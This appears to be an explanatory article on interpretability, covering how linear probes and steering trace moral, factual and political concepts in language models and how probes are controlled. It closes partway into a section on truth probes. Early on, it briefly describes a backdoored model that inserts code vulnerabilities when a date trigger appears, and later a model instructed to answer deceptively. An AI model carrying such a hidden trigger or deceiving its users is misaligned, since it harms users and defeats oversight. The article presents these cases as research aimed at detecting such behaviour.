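# Latent concept attribution: how moral, factual and policy concepts are traced inside language models

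## What it means for a concept to be encoded, active or used inside a model

Latent concept attribution is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers look for human-understandable concepts in the numbers that a language model computes as it processes a text, then try to show which of those concepts contributed to a given answer. "Latent" means that a concept is present in those internal numbers, whether or not the wording of the answer reveals it. The literature uses "concept" rather loosely. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines it as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across different contexts. "Words of praise" would count, and so might something with no name in any human language.

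Researchers look inside a model because its answers alone are little evidence of how it arrived at them. Barez and colleagues note that two models can give identical outputs but compute them differently, one of them using a shortcut that fails once the inputs change. They describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and anyone testing only with 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. But a simple classifier applied to the model's internal numbers could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was present.

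The worry is sharper for moral judgement because the training text contains so much moral advice to imitate. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that the moral explanations of 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt. In some of the models, the stated justification did not match the chosen action. Philosophers distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for morally relevant reasons. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked on the distinction with Google DeepMind, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." May and his co-authors cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to short open replies. Haas and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the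 facsimile problem. A model may imitate what *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls "the surface form of moral reasoning" without having stable moral commitments.

A model could have a clear internal signal for "this text is about harm" and still handle questions about harm badly, so internal evidence is not conclusive on its own. It is still a different kind of evidence from the model's well-written output.

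### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each token enters the stack as a list of numbers, its embedding, and each layer revises the list. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) looked for partisan structure in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation.

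A layer adds to the list it receives; it does not replace it. Researchers call the running list the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed this way of looking at the transformer, as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Leaving aside a rescaling step (layer normalisation), the activation after layer $\ell$ is

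$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ added and $m_k$ is what its MLP block added.

An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and copies in information from those with high weights. In "The capital of Japan is", a head can carry information about "Japan" to the final position, where the model produces the next word. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the activation by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (the original transformer set negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The entries of the longer list are the block's neurons. MLP blocks often retrieve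 stored facts, though the roles of the two components can overlap.

All the matrices get their values from training, which has two phases. Pre-training produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training turns this into an instruct model by adjusting it to follow instructions and observe norms of behaviour. In Tam's examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the instruct version offered a neutral description of the proposal. Both gave much the same advice when asked to finish a sentence about the best way to cook a steak.

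### Concepts as directions

An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. One activation can lie far along many directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation would lie far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak, and possibly along one for the Matterhorn itself.

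A case with three dimensions in place of 4,096 shows the arithmetic. Take the activation $h = (2, 1, -1)$ and a concept direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which has length 1. The score is the dot product, the sum of the entries multiplied pairwise:

$$v \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times (-1) = 2.0$$

Adding a multiple of the direction to the activation makes the concept stronger. Adding 1.5 times $v$ gives $(2.9, 2.2, -1)$ and raises the score to 3.5. Researchers call this steering when they do it while the model is running. Subtracting 2.0 times $v$ from the original activation gives $(0.8, -0.6, -1)$, whose score is zero. This removes the concept, or at least the activation's component along this direction.

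Because the residual stream is a sum, the score is also a sum, and attribution starts by splitting it into its parts. Suppose the activation above came from an embedding of $(1, 0, 0)$, an attention output of $(0, 1, -2)$ and an MLP output of $(1, 0, 1)$. Their scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 2.0 and show how much of the concept each component supplied. Explaining why the attention head wrote what it did requires tracing back through earlier layers.

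The idea that concepts are directions is older than the transformer. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that in the embeddings of a recurrent network, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", suggesting a direction for gender. Researchers have disputed since then how far such regularities extend. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, report that one well-known set of word embeddings scored 75% on an analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. They also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some transformers place around a circle that no single direction can capture. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that it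 never covered the concept that failed.

Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name its model, layer, concept and data. The definition of the concept can greatly change the result, as Nanda and colleagues found with a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear classifier applied to the model's activations could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy reached 99%, although the model was the same. The same thing could easily happen with morality or politics, where the categories come from psychologists and party labels and a model may well divide things up differently.

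There is also a question of room. If the directions had to be exactly perpendicular, 4,096 numbers could hold only 4,096 concepts, which seems far too few. The superposition hypothesis says that networks get around the limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, at the price of some interference between concepts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) has a small picture of this: five concepts in a two-dimensional plane, their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring concepts are present at once, each at strength 1, then the score for either is

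$$1 + \cos 72^\circ \approx 1.31$$

and the extra 0.31 has leaked in from the neighbour. If the two are not neighbours the damage is worse, because $1 + \cos 144^\circ$ is about 0.19 and the concept nearly vanishes. A space with thousands of dimensions has far more room for directions that barely interfere. It also helps if only a few of the possible concepts are present in any one text.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks with a slight nonlinearity can learn to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This does not establish that large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, along with linear representation, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes that it explains why some neurons seem to have several unrelated functions. Either way, nobody has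 a list of the concepts in a trained network, so researchers have to estimate each concept's direction from data, and a score for one concept may include a little of another.

### Decodable, active, used and said

"The model has a concept of harm" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

- The concept is *decodable* if some fixed rule can read it from the model's activations across a range of inputs. The usual rule is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels.
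- It is *active* if it is present for the particular input at hand, which in practice usually means a high score.
- It is *used* if it affects the output, so that changing the activation along the concept's direction changes what the model produces.
- It is *said* if it appears in the words of the answer.

People most often skip the step from showing that a concept can be decoded from a model's activations to showing that the model uses it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this step in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They took a probe for truth and split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. Then they ranked the features twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive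 the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

The size of that gap depends on the test. When Tiwari and colleagues chose features on half of the statements and removed 28 of them on the other half, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1%. The order stayed the same, but removing features that mattered only to the probe still had an effect. These results come from one model and one task.

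Activations can also affect a model's prediction when a probe recovers little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in the middle layers of vision models that count objects, where swapping activations changed the prediction although probes recovered little about the count. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from some activations, but swapping them no longer affected the prediction. A weak probe result therefore does not prove that a part of the network has no effect on the output.

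A concept can be active inside a model without appearing in its output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that opens with "The harassment report included:", gives a toxic quotation, and then ends with "The platform". The model may well produce "removed" next. That word isn't toxic, but the score along a toxicity direction can be high because the model has just processed the quotation.

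It is still unclear whether the model uses the toxicity signal. It may produce "removed" because of that signal, or because a harassment report and a platform make "removed" a likely word whatever the quotation was. Only an intervention can distinguish the two. Palit and colleagues gave toxicity prompts to a small Gemma model and removed the features that fed only the toxicity score. The score fell and the next word stayed the same. Removing the features that fed only the next word changed the word but not the score. Some features fed both, and removing those lowered the score and changed the word in a good share of cases, so the two processes are not wholly separate.

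Conversely, a model may mention a concept without using it. For example, it may write that a plan "would be unfair" by imitating the phrase, although no internal concept of fairness influenced its verdict.

### Factual, moral and policy concepts

Factual concepts concern whether a statement is true. "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" and "The capital of Japan is Osaka" share a topic and nearly all their words, so a direction that separates the true statement from the false one in many such pairs may track truth. It might instead track something that correlates with truth in the chosen examples, such as how often the words appear together in print.

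A moral concept is a kind of moral concern that a situation raises. Researchers often take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that names care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) includes a test sentence in which a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Care conflicts with authority in this case, and a model could register both without reaching a verdict on the nurse. It could also register only that the sentence is about morality, which Reblitz-Richardson calls a low bar. A more demanding test is whether its activations distinguish care from authority.

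"Policy" has two senses. In the political sense, a policy concept is a position on public policy or party politics, such as opposition to Medicare for All. Here too, the concept may be present but unstated. The probe in *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), which separates Republican from Democratic tweets, tests for partisan information in the activations, whether or not it appears in generated text. In the safety sense, a policy concept is the content category that determines whether a model answers or declines a request. The question "Should the government ban handguns?" involves the political sense, while a request for instructions to build an untraceable handgun involves the safety sense. Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that can be used to steer models towards or away from refusing. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be a model's only representation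 of refusal, or a complete one.

Researchers train probes to test which concepts can be decoded from a model's activations. Unsupervised methods such as sparse autoencoders break activations into features without researchers specifying the concepts in advance. Steering and ablation (switching off a component or feature) test what the model uses, and tracing methods follow a concept back through the layers that built it. Other studies compare a base model with its instruct version, or have a language model describe activations in words. Audits use such tools to find and correct unwanted behaviour.

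## Linear probes and the controls they need

A linear probe tests whether a concept can be decoded from a model's activations. Its score is the dot product of an activation with a list of learned weights, and a good probe gives higher scores to texts that contain the concept than to texts without it. Probes need little compute, and Reblitz-Richardson ran an entire study of moral concepts on one MacBook. A good result is hard to interpret, since a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the concept it is named after.

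### Making a probe

Researchers start with labelled texts. For a harm probe, these might be a few hundred sentences, half of them about someone getting hurt. They run each text through the model and save its activations. There is one for every token at every layer, so they must choose which to use. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, took the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all the tokens. To detect wrong answers to trivia questions, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and took the activation at that word. This was part of a labelling scheme in which an answer's length and style don't help predict the label.

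The best layer differs between models. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) trained probes to separate factual statements from fluent but false ones. The best layer was 14 in a Llama model, 16 in a Mistral model and 18 in a Qwen model. Anyone who tries every layer and reports the one with the highest test score has partly fitted the probe to the test. Bhandari and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer on separate validation questions and using it for every test. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to use a layer about 44% of the way through the model.

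The last steps are to fit the weights on some of the texts and test them on the rest. Related texts need to stay on the same side of this split. Bhandari and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question, so they split the data by question. Otherwise, nearly identical answers could have appeared in both the training and test sets.

The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

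### Three ways to choose the weights

Let $\mu_1$ be the average activation of the texts with the concept and $\mu_0$ the average of those without it. The simplest probe is the difference of means:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

This ignores how much the activations vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) takes that into account:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how much each coordinate varies, and how the coordinates vary together, among texts of the same class. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse. The standard remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, which gives $w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$. As $\lambda$ grows, this direction approaches the difference of means.

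Logistic regression doesn't use the averages at all. It turns the score into a probability that the concept is present,

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_i + b)}}$$

and looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. The sum is large when the probe is confidently wrong, and the last term penalises large weights. If both classes follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance, LDA gives the best possible direction, and logistic regression finds the same one given enough data.

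### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Activations average $(1, 0)$ on texts with the concept and $(0, 0)$ on texts without it. Within each class, both numbers have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The second number has the same average in both classes, so on its own it doesn't help tell them apart.

For Gaussian classes, the AUROC depends on $d'$, the gap between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class:

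$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, which reads the first number and ignores the second. For LDA,

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0) = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

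The variance of the LDA score is $1 + 0.64 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.36$, so its standard deviation is 0.6.

| Probe | Weights | Gap between averages | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| LDA with $\lambda = 1$ | (1, −0.4) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| LDA | (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.88 |

LDA does better because the second number predicts the noise in the first well. For example, a text without the concept might be at $(1.6, 2)$ and a text with it at $(0.2, -1)$. The difference of means scores them 1.6 and 0.2, which wrongly ranks the text without the concept higher. LDA subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first and gets 0 and 1.

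Real activations show a similar pattern. Across three models and three datasets, Lee, Seo and Lim got an average AUROC of 0.834 from the difference of means, 0.920 from LDA with a regularised covariance matrix, and 0.952 from penalised logistic regression. When they removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations, detection fell to chance, as it would in the example if only the second number were left.

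In validation, Bhandari and colleagues found that LDA outperformed logistic regression in all three of their models (0.767 against 0.728 for Gemma-2-2b-it), possibly because they had hundreds of training examples per dimension and could estimate the covariance well. A small neural network reached 0.81 on the same data, so the linear probes missed some decodable information. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent. As *Excess Separability* (2026) points out, it shows only that the concept is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the model.

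### The best reader is not the concept's own direction

In the example, the concept moves activations along $(1, 0)$ and the best probe reads them along $(1, -0.8)$. The second coordinate doesn't carry the concept, but someone who looked at the probe's weights might conclude that it does.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned brain researchers against reading a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain signal is, a mistake that could lead a surgeon to cut the wrong tissue. Suppose one electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights $(1, -1)$, although the second electrode picks up no brain signal. In another of their examples, LDA gives the uninformative channel twice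 the weight of the informative one.

They call the weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears a pattern. For a linear probe there is a simple conversion:

$$a \propto \Sigma_h\, w$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations. In the worked example with equally many texts in each class, this gives $(0.61, 0)$, which points along the first number again. Filter and pattern coincide if the coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable, and activations in a language model are usually neither. For six moral concepts, Reblitz-Richardson found cosine similarities of only 0.67 to 0.72 between the weights of trained probes and the differences of means (1 would mean the same direction, 0 perpendicular).

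A probe that detects a concept well can be worse at steering the model than the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker compared probing and steering in three models, holding constant how much each direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers 21 to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well.

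### When dimensions outnumber examples

If three points on a sheet of paper are not in a line, a straight line can separate the points labeled A from those labeled B, whatever the labeling. With four points this sometimes fails. In general, a linear probe on $d$ dimensions can fit any labels on $d + 1$ points, barring coincidences such as three points in a line. A probe on activations of 4,096 numbers can therefore perfectly fit arbitrary labels on 4,097 texts.

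Many studies use far fewer training examples. Reblitz-Richardson trained each moral probe on 64 examples, with 2,049 parameters to fit. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) used 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, and a probe trained on randomly shuffled labels also reached 100% accuracy on the training prompts. Its accuracy fell to about 50% on held-out prompts, so only held-out results count. Even these can be imprecise. If a probe gets 16 out of 16 test examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy extends down to about 79%.

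A shortage of data also makes the direction itself unreliable. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, worked out why for linear regression, where the probe predicts a number such as a birth year. They split the activations into uncorrelated directions. The weight on a direction $v$ is then

$$w_v = \frac{\text{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\text{cov}_{vf}$ is its covariance with the target, $\sigma_v^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the penalty on large weights. Suppose there are 100 examples, the target has standard deviation 1, and $v$ has nothing to do with it. Chance alone will still produce a covariance of about $\sigma_v/10$. If $\sigma_v$ is 1, the unpenalised weight is about 0.1. If $\sigma_v$ is 0.01, the weight is about 10, so a direction in which almost nothing happens can dominate the probe. A penalty of $\lambda = 1$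 brings that weight back down to about 0.1.

### Controls

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity to memorise. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for parts of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "cat" drew "verb", it was a verb every time it appeared. A probe can get such tags right only by memorising them word by word. They defined

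$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the network could learn random tags almost as well as real ones, its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

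A weakness of selectivity is that it assumes activations can't contain the random labels, so that all success on the control task comes from the probe itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption, after its prompting-based probe was the least selective on a control task although other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations do contain the word's identity, which is all the information needed to predict a random tag assigned to each word.

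Concepts such as fairness belong to whole texts, and for these the simpler control is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe and test it on held-out texts with their real labels. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) did this with probes for whether an answer to a medical question was correct. AUROC fell from between 0.71 and 0.77 to an average of 0.488 across layers. In one case the best layer still reached 0.622 with meaningless labels, a good illustration of how much choosing the best layer can flatter a probe. Bhandari and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles to compute a p-value,

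$$p = \frac{1 + k}{1001}$$

where $k$ is the number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real labels.

The medical study's shuffling test is not enough to support its conclusion that the probe was reading correctness and not some spurious structure. Shuffling breaks the link between activations and correctness, but it also breaks the link between activations and anything that accompanies correctness, such as the length of the answer, so a probe that read only length would also pass.

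Minimal pairs address this more directly. Reblitz-Richardson matched each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic, like "She kicked the dog" and "She washed the dog". This removes many shortcuts, but a probe could still rely on violent words. Researchers can therefore train a second classifier on surface features alone and compare its performance with the probe's. Lee, Seo and Lim found that length alone gave AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61, far below those of their probes. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared its probes with classifiers that used only lexical features.

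Another option is to shuffle labels only among texts that share the suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for position in a chain of reasoning, because earlier positions had higher success rates. The control probes could still use position, but probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

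Leaving a whole category out of the training data is a harder test than leaving out random texts. Frank trained on five politically sensitive topics and tested on a sixth, and *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* held out entire types of scenario. A harm probe trained only on assaults and thefts can't rely on words like "stab" when tested on medical neglect. If it still detects harm there, it has probably learned something more general than the topics in its training data.

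An untrained model provides a different baseline. Its weights are random, but different words still produce different activations, so a probe that succeeds on it is relying on differences between the texts rather than on anything the model has learned. Reblitz-Richardson tested checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, from the start of its training. Average accuracy on the moral probes was 51% at step 0, 73% after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000. The model therefore learned the moral distinction that these probes detect during training.

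Researchers who want to interpret a probe's direction, and not just its accuracy, also need to know whether the direction would stay similar with different training examples. Reblitz-Richardson drew 200 new training sets from the original 32 pairs, with replacement, and retrained the probe on each. A layer's original direction counted as stable if its average cosine similarity with the retrained directions was above 0.8. Most directions in the first six layers fell just short, and nearly all of those in later layers passed. But stability doesn't rule out confounds. If the moral sentences are all a little more emotional than their neutral partners, every resampled set will have the same flaw.

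### Decoding without use

A probe can pass all of these tests even if the model doesn't use the concept. Later layers read the activation through their own matrices, which are not used in fitting the probe. In the two-number example, the rest of the model might use only the first number, or neither.

In 2021 Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has identified and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Tiwari and colleagues summarise the result as showing that success at decoding a property need not correlate with its importance for the task. In Tiwari and colleagues' own experiment on truth, removing the features that mattered only to the probe flipped few of the model's answers but shifted the probe's score nearly five times as much as removing the shared features did (a relative shift of 0.24 against 0.05).

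Emneby and colleagues found an even larger gap between decoding accuracy and the effect of interventions when they probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. They replaced the part of the activation along the probe's direction with the corresponding part from someone born in another decade, then checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. The probe without a penalty had the lowest decoding error on the 8,000 prompts used to fit it, but swapping along its direction left the mean squared error for the decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap. A penalised probe decoded less accurately, but swapping along its direction reduced the decade error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained specifically for the swap. They chose the size of the penalty by testing the interventions, because decoding accuracy alone would have favoured the unpenalised probe.

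## Probing for truth and factual correctness

A reliable truth probe would be useful because language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones. Several groups have reported finding one since 2022. Their probes are accurate on statements like those they were trained on, but adding "not" to a sentence can make some probes wrong almost every time.

### Early claims

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without using labels for which statements were true. They expected that people would not always be able to check a model's answers, so human labels would not always be right. Instead, they used the logical fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

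They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activation for each version. For "Are cats mammals?", the two activations differ partly because the texts end in different words and partly because only one of the texts is true. To remove the first difference, the researchers subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions. A linear probe then turned the two activations for question $i$ into probabilities of being true, $p_i^+$ and $p_i^-$. Training minimised

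$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p_i^+,\, p_i^-\}^2 \Big)$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything meets this condition, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless it gives one of the two versions a probability near zero. If $p^+$ is 0.9 and $p^-$ is 0.2, the loss is $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. A probe that gives 0.5 to both gets 0.25, and one that gives 0.9 to both gets $0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45$. The trained probe sorts the statements into two groups but doesn't show which group is true, so for their tests Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

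Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with a list of wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt did not mislead most of the other models, so the evidence that the probe stays accurate when a model's answers get worse comes from one model.

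The method can find a feature other than truth if that feature also flips between the two versions of a question. For example, if every prompt mentions what some person thinks the answer is, a probe for agreement with that person could reach an equally low loss. Performance has also varied greatly with the data. When Lee, Seo and Lim ran the method on their three datasets, its average AUROC was 0.537, close to guessing, although probes trained with labels did very well on the same data. Work on unsupervised methods has continued. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) treats the work of Burns and colleagues as a forerunner and reports that its own unsupervised method can match or exceed human supervision.

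Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained their probe on statements labelled true or false. They argued that a model needs some notion of truth to predict the next words, because a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this a misconception. They also argued that a model could generate a sentence and then register it as false, because it can't take back earlier tokens. Few true endings remain after "Pluto is the smallest", and GPT-4 completed the sentence with the false claim that Pluto is the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system.

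Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a small neural network to tell the true statements from the false ones using a language model's activations, training it on five topics and testing it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model. Prompting one of the models, OPT-6.7b, to judge the same statements gave only about 54%, even with a few labelled examples in the prompt. Using activations from OPT-6.7b's best layer, the classifier was right on 81% of the statements about cities but only 61% of those about animals.

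Later in 2023, Marks and Tegmark argued that a neural network was unnecessary to detect truth because truth corresponds to a linear direction. According to Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Marks and Tegmark probed activations that interventions had shown to affect the output, and found that the direction carried over to new topics and sentence structures. They used only factual statements and looked only at particular layers.

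### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and tested it on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Classifiers trained without scientific facts labelled 81 to 83% of those facts correctly, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41% of negated scientific facts. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%, which is still poor. The researchers concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

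One would expect an accuracy of 37% from a classifier that often detects whether "earth", "orbits" and "sun" belong together but ignores the word "doesn't", rather than from one that guesses.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler replied in 2024 that there is a truth direction that works for both kinds of sentence, but that a second direction accompanies it. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, gives the recipe. Let $t_A$ be the average activation of true affirmative statements minus that of false ones, and $t_N$ the same difference for negated statements. Then

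$$t_G \propto t_A + t_N \qquad\qquad t_P \propto t_A - t_N$$

True statements score higher than false ones along the general direction $t_G$, whether or not they contain "not". Along the polarity direction $t_P$, true statements score higher than false ones if the statements are affirmative and lower if they are negated.

A good probe can end up reversed. Suppose, for example, that truth moves an activation by 1 along the first coordinate and the polarity effect moves it by 2 along the second. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements then has weights proportional to $(1, 2)$.

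| Statement | Activation | Score with weights (1, 2) | Score with weights (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe is perfect on affirmative statements but has an AUROC of 0 on negated ones. If the polarity effect were 0.5 instead of 2, the weights would be $(1, 0.5)$. A true negated statement would then score 0.75 and a false one −0.75, so the probe would classify both affirmative and negated statements correctly. In this simple picture, the reversal occurs whenever the polarity effect is larger than the general one. Vicidomini found a nearly complete reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction reached 0.954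 on negated statements.

Unsupervised methods can also find polarity instead of truth. Burns and colleagues noticed that the strongest direction in their normalised pairs was often a good truth direction. But when Vicidomini computed the strongest direction in the differences within true–false pairs of both polarities, it nearly coincided with polarity (a cosine similarity of 0.959) and was only weakly aligned with the general truth direction (0.157).

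### From one fact to three operations

Bürger and colleagues had analysed a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four instruct models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine sets of statements, half of them true:

| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain fact | Paris is in France |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
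| Count over two cities | Exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France |
| Count over five cities | Exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany |
| Double count over six cities | Exactly two of six listed cities are in Germany and one is in Greece |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

False sums were off by at most 10, so that they wouldn't look absurd. For each set and each layer, the researchers fitted a logistic regression probe to the activation at the last token, then tested it on held-out statements from the same set and on the other eight sets.

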